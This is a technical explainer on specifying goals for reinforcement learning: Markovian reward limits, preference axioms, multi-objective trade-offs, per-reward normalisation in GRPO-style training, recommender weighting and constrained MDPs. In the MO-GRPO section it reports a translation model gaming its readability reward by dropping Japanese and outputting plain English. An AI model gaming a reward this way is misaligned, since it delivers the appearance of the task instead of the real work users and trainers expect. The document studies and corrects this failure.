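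Memory doesn't help the owner who ranks policies by the lower of two averages, because tossing a coin between two routes still earns the average of their returns. Nor can any reward, with or without memory, reproduce a full ranking by CVaR. For example, if a gamble has an even chance of ending with 0 or 2 points, its worst 5% of outcomes are all 0, so it has the same CVaR as a certain 0. Any expected value would put the gamble halfway between a certain 0 and a certain 2. A later section discusses how to train for such measures.

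### Tasks about what remains possible

Skalse and Abate's third theorem concerns instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot following this instruction must keep a way back open, but it need not go back. They call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward, $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, p)$, depends on the transition function $p$ as well as on the state and action, because $p$ determines where the robot could go next.

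Suppose a robot works in two buildings with the same layout, but one door locks behind it only in the first building. The robot should avoid that door in the first building and may use it freely in the second. An ordinary reward function gives the same number for going through the door in both buildings, so it can't be right for both.

A suitable reward exists for any one building. The designer lists the states the robot can't return from and penalises it for entering them. More generally, the theorem shows that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't depend on the environment.

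A reward written for one environment may be enough for a robot that never leaves its warehouse. Skalse and Abate object that writing it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. The reward can also go out of date when somebody fits a new lock. If the designer made it from a simulator, it will contain the simulator's mistakes. Guarding against such mistakes is one of the main reasons to want a modal task, because a robot that keeps well away from places where it could quickly get into danger has some margin for error if the real world is riskier than the simulation.

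Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such tasks. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could return to the start from each state, and it multiplies the main reward by a measure of that ability. A move that leaves no way back therefore gets zero reward. They expect this method to find the best policy in small problems, but they didn't build or test it.

### Five conditions on what people want

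Skalse and Abate look at particular kinds of task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* instead works out exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can express. It treats goals as preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and proves that a reward exists if and only if these preferences meet five conditions, known as axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, people prefer one or are indifferent.
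- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if people prefer one option to another, they still do when the same third option might replace either with the same probability.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step $t$ to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which depends only on that step.

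The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that they are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility. They are enough for the history-dependent reward above. The fifth makes a Markovian reward possible, because it lets the utility build up one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor may vary from step to step here, unlike in Skalse and Abate's theorems, and this makes room for one form of risk aversion. Suppose $G$ is the plain sum of non-negative rewards over a finite run, and its utility is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$ for some positive $\alpha$. If the first step earns $r$ and the rest of the run earns $G'$, then

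$$1 - e^{-\alpha (r + G')} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha G'}\right)$$

Under exponential utility, a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have. The designer can therefore set the step's reward to $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$ and discount all later rewards by a factor of $e^{-\alpha r}$, without keeping track of past rewards.

Limits on an average violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery robot has three settings, and its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than 5 damaged parcels a day on average. The fast setting delivers 100 parcels a day and damages 8, the medium one delivers 60 and damages 4, and the slow one delivers 20 and damages none. The owner prefers medium to fast because fast exceeds the limit. But if the robot has to use the slow setting on a random half of days, it averages 60 deliveries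 and 4 damaged parcels with fast on the other days, or 40 and 2 with medium. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers fast on the other days because it delivers more.

The axioms make it possible to sort the earlier examples by what goes wrong.

| What people want | Condition it breaks | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| The same side in both corridors | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
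| A high square root of the total reward | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, with a running total |
| Safety first, speed only to break ties | Continuity | No |
| The most deliveries within a limit on average damage | Independence and continuity | No |
| The best result on the worse of two averages | Independence | No |
| No verdict between two values, such as justice and mercy | Completeness | No |
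| Always being able to return | The assumption that goals concern only what happens | No |

When a preference violates an axiom, whether the fault lies with the reward or the preference is partly a philosophical question. Circular preferences seem like a mistake, but refusing to rank justice against mercy may not be. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals with incomparable values, and says researchers should be aware of this restriction.

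Strict priorities may be the easiest of these preferences to accommodate. A result from the 1950s shows that dropping the continuity assumption leads to lists of utilities, compared by their first entries, with ties broken by the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this result and identifies a simple condition under which preferences need two reward numbers instead of one. It also shows that the best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones, unlike the best policies in problems with limits on averages.

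### No format does everything

If one number per step is too restrictive, designers can state objectives in other ways. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. It counts one format as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can.

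Subramani and colleagues found no format that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. For example, reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the stairs" or "eventually reach the door", can each express some tasks that the other can't. A few very general formats can express everything that the formats below them in expressiveness can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise these in general.

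Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Within those limits, a designer must choose a format that suits the task. The choice also affects systems that learn their reward from people, because many reward-learning methods assume that the reward is Markovian. If no Markovian reward expresses what people want, collecting more of their judgements won't help the system find one.

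## How can a system trade several objectives against each other?

When several objectives don't fit into one reward, a designer can give the system a separate reward for each. Multi-objective reinforcement learning models this as an MDP whose reward function $\mathbf{r}(s, a, s')$ returns a vector at every step, with one entry per objective. Each policy then has a vector of expected returns, $(J_1, \dots, J_k)$, and someone chooses a rule for comparing these vectors.

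### The Pareto front and the weighted sum

Some policies can be compared without a rule for trading off the objectives. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so any policy that does better than one of them on one objective does worse on another.

The delivery robot's three routes scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for punctuality and care. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A fourth route scoring (3, 4) would not be on the front, because the (4, 4) route is just as careful and more punctual.

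Dominance only removes options that nobody should want. To choose among the rest, designers usually turn the scores into one number, which is known as scalarisation. The simplest form is a weighted sum. With a weight of $w$ on punctuality and $1-w$ on care, the routes score

$$A: 10w \qquad B: 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 \qquad C: 10(1-w)$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so A or C always scores at least 5, and no weights make B the best route. An owner who wants decent results on both measures can't get them by adjusting the weights, because the robot will only switch between A and C.

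Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain this geometrically. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line, at an angle set by the weights, across a chart of the possible results until it touches the last one. The line can touch any part of the front that bulges outwards, but it misses points in a dent, such as B, which lies between A and C.

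### A coin toss between two routes

The coin toss between A and C from the previous section averages (5, 5), which dominates B. So B is no longer on the Pareto front once the robot may act at random, even though with the coin toss it scores zero on one of the two objectives every day.

Whether the coin toss is better than B depends on when the owner applies the utility function, which measures how good a combination of results is. Suppose utility is the lower of the two scores.

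| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the averages | Average of the daily utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Route B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Route C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The literature has a name for each calculation. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one run and $u$ is the utility function, the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR) are

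$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026), SER suits people who care about the balance over many runs, while ESR suits people who care about the balance within each run. A courier firm that publishes monthly figures might accept SER. But a patient takes a course of treatment once, and a good average across patients doesn't help if half are cured with terrible side effects and the other half have no side effects but aren't cured.

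The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But no weighted sum can make the coin toss better than both A and C, as the previous section showed.

### Known weights, unknown weights and changing weights

If the owner knows the right weights and they won't change, the simplest method is to add up the weighted rewards and train one policy with an ordinary algorithm.

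People often don't know how to weight the objectives until they see what each choice leads to, or they change their minds. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) notes, for example, that clinicians may change how much weight they give to different measures of a patient's health. In such cases, a designer can train a separate policy for each of many weightings and let people choose from the results. This works well for two objectives, where weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations, but with five objectives the same steps would require training 1,001 policies.

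Another option, which takes less computation, is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. The training software varies the weights from run to run, and the user sets them afterwards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a 2019 method that learns such a policy for any mixture of objectives. Developers of language models have used the same idea, and have also blended separately trained models. Lu and colleagues note that these methods are flexible but still rely on weighted sums, so they can miss the same trade-offs where the Pareto front dents inward.

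Changing the weights can also expose faults in the rest of the system. Sharma and colleagues studied agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. If the model is too simple to capture everything, training can focus it on what matters most for the current reward. In a simulated cancer treatment, an agent with such a model earned a return of 12.4 at the weighting it was trained for, but averaged only 8.0 over a range of weightings, even though it made a new plan for each one. Training the model for the whole range raised the average to 10.1 but lowered the return at the original weighting to 11.0.

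### Strict priorities and curved utilities

Some people don't want to trade objectives against each other at all. Under a lexicographic ordering, the robot compares routes on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. An owner who puts punctuality first gets route A, and would still get it if another route scored (9.9, 10).

A threshold makes this less extreme. If any punctuality score of 4 or more counts as good enough, A and B tie on punctuality, and B wins on care. This gives the owner the compromise that no weights could produce, but a small change in the threshold can reverse the choice. With a threshold of 4.1, the robot goes back to A.

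A curved utility function avoids the cliff. For example, adding the square roots of the scores gives B a utility of 4 and the other two routes about 3.2, because a gain counts for more where the score is low. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour functions like this, which magnify losses more than gains. They report that an agent with such a function learned faster than one with a threshold in BreakableBottles, a small test problem. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious function might never act, because almost every action harms at least one objective.

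The Chebyshev rule, which is also non-linear, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 6 for B and 10 for each of the other routes, so B is again the best choice. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this rule to logs from the short-video app Kuaishou, with separate rewards for clicks, likes, comments, dislikes and watch time. Because the test used logs, it can't show how users would have responded to the new policy.

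### Rewards that the agent still needs after training

When a curved utility applies to each run, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. In Vamplew and Foale's example, chance first gives the agent (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent then chooses which of the two to receive next. Utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that knows its first reward chooses the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't know chooses the same reward again half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

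The usual remedy is the one from the previous section, to add the accrued reward to the state:

$$s_t^A = \Big(s_t,\ \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \mathbf{r}_i\Big)$$

Vamplew and Foale noticed that, unlike an ordinary policy, one that depends on its running total of rewards still needs to receive rewards after training, even if it never learns anything more. Earlier researchers had overlooked this practical consequence.

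If a policy's state includes accrued reward, the system must keep calculating rewards after training. This is easy in a video game or in online trading, where software can do it, but harder for robots. Researchers have used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to calculate rewards while robots learned to fold clothes, open doors or handle fluids. A robot with an ordinary policy doesn't need this equipment outside the laboratory, but one that tracks accrued reward does, and a broken reward sensor can cause bad decisions even if the robot still sees its surroundings perfectly.

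Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. But a prediction can leave out information the agent needs. In their example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of the two possibilities, and the agent would again choose wrongly half the time. Suppose it could instead take a safe path that always ends with (3, 3). The gamble is worth 4 with true rewards but only 2 with predicted ones, so the safe path, worth 3, is better only when the agent has to rely on predictions. They therefore advise using the predictions during training too if the true rewards won't be available later.

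The problem disappears in some settings, such as when rewards arrive only at the end of a run. The argument also rests on two toy examples, which prove that the problem exists but can't show how much performance a real robot would lose.

### What does a weight of 0.5 mean?

With a weighted sum, a lot depends on setting the weights well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in 2020 by mixing two rewards:

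$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$$

Here $r_b$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is the number of safety constraints the agent satisfies at that step. They trained two algorithms with different values of $\alpha$ on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with three different bodies. As $\alpha$ rose, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but when it rose too far, their task performance quickly deteriorated.

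The mixture is deliberately naive, and knowing how much people value safety isn't enough to choose $\alpha$, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. Since $r_c$ is a count, adding constraints to the list increases the overall weight of safety even if $\alpha$ stays the same.

### How a training algorithm changes the weights

For language models, the training algorithm can change the effective weights again. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the software measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

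$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

This number, the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely. When there are several rewards, developers generally add them up and apply the formula to the total.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when several rewards are added together, the ones that vary most dominate. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

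They saw the effect when they used GRPO to train a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward scored accuracy and the other scored readability, and the readability reward varied more. The model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99.

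The repair is to normalise each reward separately and add them up afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

With this change and equal weights, the Llama model improved slightly on both rewards. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated its translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for translations from ordinary GRPO. With two other base models, ordinary GRPO also beat the original, so summing the rewards doesn't always make a model worse. Separate normalisation still did better than ordinary GRPO with all three models.

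*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) arrives at nearly the same formula for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can pass or fail two checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the other answer passes both checks, although the difference in quality is larger. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then normalises again across the whole batch to keep the numbers in a stable range.

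Liu and colleagues tested this on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five training runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation worked much worse, and the model never learned the format.

### When lowering a weight does nothing

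Normalising each reward separately puts them on a common scale, but the weight given to a reward may still have little effect. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. When a smaller model was trained, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined.

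Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

It worked better to change the reward itself, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over the limit |
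|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changes in the weight also had a steadier effect with the conditional reward. The gains in accuracy are less certain than the changes in length, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 4 percentage points is little more than one problem. On MATH, an easier test, the two algorithms differed by less than a point.

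For a single answer, the conditional reward resembles a lexicographic ordering. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. But training maximises the average reward, so correctness doesn't take strict priority over brevity. A model that gets 70% of problems right with short answers averages 1.4, while one that gets every problem right with long answers averages only 1.

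*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) instead enforces the priority when computing the advantage. It normalises a main reward and a side reward separately, then combines them so that an answer that scores poorly on the main reward never ranks above one that scores well on it.

### Weights that drift during training

A weight can also change its effect as the model improves. Suppose a developer adds a side reward for style with a tiny weight $\lambda$ of 0.01, so that it can never outweigh correctness. Early in training, a group contains right and wrong answers, and correctness dominates. Later, the model gets every answer to an easy prompt right, so the answers differ only in style. If $b_i$ is the style score of answer $i$, $\bar{b}$ is the group's average and $s_b$ is its standard deviation, GRPO gives

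$$A_i = \frac{\lambda b_i - \lambda \bar{b}}{\lambda s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b}$$

The weight cancels, so style counts as much for this prompt as correctness did before. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this effect for a model that learns from its own majority vote, where the main reward goes to answers that agree with most of the others. The answers may all agree and still be wrong, in which case the side reward determines which wrong answers training favors.

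Lu and colleagues instead deliberately adjust rewards during training. One of their methods tracks the hypervolume, the area (or volume) of results that the policies found so far match or beat. Measured from (0, 0), the three delivery routes have a hypervolume of 16, all of it from B, and adding the coin toss raises it to 25. When a new version of the model increases the hypervolume, the method multiplies the next rewards by a larger factor, up to 2.

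They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give correct, short and clear answers to mathematics problems, using three algorithms and three sets of weights. The method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and the other five gave mixed results. It is doubtful that much of this gain comes from a better balance between the objectives, because the factor multiplies them all equally. It therefore changes the size of the training steps more than the trade-off, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it. Their second method does shift weight towards the objectives whose improvement helps the others most, and they report better Pareto fronts than with fixed weights.

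### Rewards that overlap

Normalising each reward separately gives them all the same variance, but they have equal influence only if they are uncorrelated. Suppose a developer uses three rewards, two of which measure almost the same thing. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, each of those two has a correlation of about 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has only 0.45, so the developer has in effect given one objective double weight.

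Overlap also affects ordinary GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the standard deviation GRPO divides by depends on how the rewards vary together (their covariances). If two rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, rise and fall together, their total has a standard deviation of 2. If they conflict, with a correlation of −0.9, the total's standard deviation is about 0.45, and the same difference in total reward produces an advantage more than four times as large. Rewards on a large scale can dominate this adjustment, so CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale.

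Reports on separate normalisation differ. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model on two groups of rewards, one of which measured the model's own confidence. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down with a plain sum. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on five rewards, including ones for correct answers, use of evidence and cost. None of his four versions of separate normalisation beat a single total in which the other rewards depended on correctness. He attributes this to correlation between the rewards, because an agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers well and spend more. His evidence is thin, since he used his own variant of the method, one version crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory.

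Even well-balanced rewards can reinforce the wrong part of an answer. A format check may concern only a few tokens, but GDPO spreads that check's advantage over the whole text. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model reread its answer with and without the information that each check uses. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive most of that reward's advantage. The paper reports faster learning and better results than the comparison methods on database queries, instructions with several requirements, and tool calls.

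### Recommender systems in live use

Engineers have long tuned the weights in recommender rankings by hand, but several companies now automate this. *ACT* (2025) describes a method that tries a grid of weights on past data, keeps those that hold chosen metrics above their minimum levels, and picks the smallest of these. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day, because users and the rest of the system change. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), language-model agents propose the weights, and live A/B tests compare them with the current settings.

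Other companies have replaced the fixed formula with a learned one that can weigh the objectives differently for each user. *Pantheon* (2025) reports that such a system increased the number of users who clicked on a live stream by 0.5% to 1.7% in four parts of one service, where a 0.1% change counts as significant. On a short-video platform with more than 400 million users, *UMRE* (2025) raised likes by 5.5% and follows by 2.7%. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) reports that a system at Kuaishou increased the time people spent in the app while slightly raising video views, which Kuaishou treats as a commercial metric.

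The companies ran these tests themselves and measured the same engagement that their systems optimise. The results therefore show that a hand-tuned formula can miss possible gains on every listed objective, but not that users were better off. Results on past data are even weaker evidence. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025), a learned ranking beat every hand-tuned set of weights, but one variant that predicted some reactions much better on past data brought no gain with live users.

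Leaving out the weights also favors some objectives over others. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes live tests with about 10 million users per group on a platform where people save images. Engineers selected six versions of a model for how well they predicted engagement of all kinds. Most engagement in the data was closeups, where a user opens an image to see it larger, so the objective mostly measured closeups. All six versions raised closeups, but saves sometimes fell. When the engineers selected models for saves instead, long clicks and the share of products in the recommendations fell.

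### Who chooses the weights?

So far, the robot has had a single owner. Suppose instead that the sender of a parcel gives punctuality a weight of 0.9 and the recipient gives care a weight of 0.9.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's score | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Recipient's score | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Adding the scores favours A or C, either of which leaves one person with almost nothing. Maximising the worse-off person's score favours B. Alternating between A and C would give each person an average of 5, but only if they both do business every day. Someone who receives one parcel a year doesn't benefit when a stranger gets a better result on another day, so choosing between SER and ESR also means deciding whose gains can offset whose losses.

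Smith and colleagues suggest treating each person's preferences as a separate objective. They regard calibrating objectives as an unsolved problem, and it is harder when the objectives belong to different people. If the sender doubles all their own scores, the sum favours A. Normalising each person's scores, as GDPO does with rewards, removes the incentive to exaggerate in this way, but it gives somebody who barely cares about the route as much influence as somebody whose medicine is in the parcel. Every algorithm involves a choice about how to weigh two people's interests against each other, because the data don't contain a common unit for them.

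In a deployed product, the company usually decides how to weight the objectives. If the policy takes the weights as an input, users could make part of that decision by setting the weights for their own feeds. This wouldn't work for a delivery route or an epidemic policy, where everyone gets the same outcome.

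## When should a requirement be a constraint instead of a term in the sum?

Someone who receives one parcel a year may have no opinion on how much weight a delivery robot should give to careful handling, but they can say how much damage is too much. Setting this limit doesn't require deciding how much damage a faster delivery is worth, because the robot has to stay within the limit however much time it could save by exceeding it.

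The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds to an ordinary MDP one or more cost functions, each of which gives a number for every step as a reward does, and a limit $d_i$ for each cost. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

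Here $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ under policy $\pi$, usually discounted in the same way as the return. A lower limit, such as a minimum level of care, fits the same form with the signs reversed.

### Why a limit is easier to defend than a weight

Suppose the operators of a warehouse robot will accept at most one safety breach a month. They can state this limit directly in a constrained MDP, where each breach counts as 1 and the monthly total may not exceed 1. With a weighted sum, they would have to find a penalty that produces about one breach a month. The right penalty depends on how much reward the robot can gain by taking risks, so they would probably have to train the robot repeatedly with different penalties and count the breaches.

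Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that the choice between a constraint and a penalty also affects accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit against the record. Raising that limit to two breaches a month is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty from 5 to 4 looks like routine tuning even though it may have the same effect. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and penalties for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

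The search for weights can also fail. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated character to reach a goal under up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight satisfied it, and with many of them the character also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations met both and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

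A finer search might have done better, but each attempt requires a full training run. Roy and colleagues instead let the designer state how often each behaviour may occur. The cost is 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of steps on which the behaviour occurs.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

The Lagrangian method turns a constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. With one cost, it combines the return and the limit in a single expression:

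$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ can't be negative. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as desired. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest possible value of $L$ is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. Choosing the policy whose lowest value of $L$ is highest therefore solves the original problem.

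For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, because $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The algorithm trains the policy on this reward, measures its cost and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the cost counts for more. When there is slack, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on the main task. The designer chooses $d$, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

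The step size still needs choosing, but a poor choice mostly affects how well the algorithm solves the problem, while a poor penalty weight changes the problem being solved. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

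### A robot that takes two routes

Suppose the delivery robot should be as punctual as possible while averaging a care score of at least 4. Routes A, B and C still score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), with punctuality first. Route B meets the care requirement with a punctuality score of 4, but taking A on 60% of days and C on 40% also meets it and raises average punctuality to 6.

For each route, the Lagrangian is punctuality plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which care exceeds 4:

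$$A: 10 - 4\lambda \qquad B: 4 \qquad C: 6\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$, A and C tie at 6. A is best below 1, and C is best above it. No multiplier makes the 60/40 mixture the only best policy, because at $\lambda = 1$ every mixture of A and C ties. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, but under the constraint the robot has to randomise or alternate between A and C to do best.

Training can oscillate for the same reason. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm finds the best route in every round.

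| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Care | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | C | 10 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | A | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | C | 10 | 0.5 |

The cycle then repeats. Over five rounds the robot averages exactly (6, 4), although no single policy scores (6, 4). If the engineers stop training after round 4 and deploy the latest policy, the robot will take route A every day and its care score will be 0.

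In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that under standard assumptions such a sequence of policies meets the limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, but that the last policy may do neither. They instead train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. In a test on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The system has to keep measuring whatever the limit applies to, a burden that Vamplew and Foale also identified for policies that track their accrued reward.

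The multiplier is also the rate at which punctuality falls as the minimum care rises. Here the multiplier is 1, so raising the minimum from 4 to 5 lowers punctuality by one point and changes the best average to (5, 5).

The right weight can change with the circumstances even if the limit doesn't. If better packaging raises route A's care score to 2, a weighted sum with the old weight of 1 gives A a total of 12 and C 10, so the robot takes A every day and averages only 2 for care. With the limit, the multiplier settles around 1.25, and the best plan uses A on 75% of days, for an average of (7.5, 4).

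### When does the method give the right answer?

The original problem finds the lowest $L$ over multipliers for each policy, then picks the policy for which this value is highest. The algorithm reverses the order. It finds the highest $L$ over policies for each multiplier, then looks for the multiplier for which this value is lowest. The two orders can give different values, and the difference is the duality gap.

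In the delivery example, the best value of $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it is 6. The best punctuality within the limit is also 6, so the gap is zero. But if the robot had to take the same route every day, its best option within the limit would be B, with a punctuality of 4, and the gap would be 2.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero under three conditions:

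- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The policy may choose its actions with any probabilities.

The proof uses the same geometry of visit counts as the earlier theorem on hackable rewards. For any two policies, another policy achieves any chosen mixture of their averages, so with randomising, the set of achievable averages has no dents that a weighted sum would miss. For neural networks the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network gets better at imitating arbitrary policies. A zero gap guarantees that the best value is right, but it doesn't determine which of the tied policies the robot should follow, as the 60/40 example shows.

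The result can fail when a limit has to hold under every plausible model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when only one model is considered.

### Three ways to control the cost

A factory may need its robot to respect a limit during training, not just at the end. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm for this. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, and chooses the one with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

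$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest allowed KL divergence from the old policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest effect, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action has on expected future cost.

This guarantee can be very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the discounted total can't exceed 100 when each step's cost is at most 1. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update.

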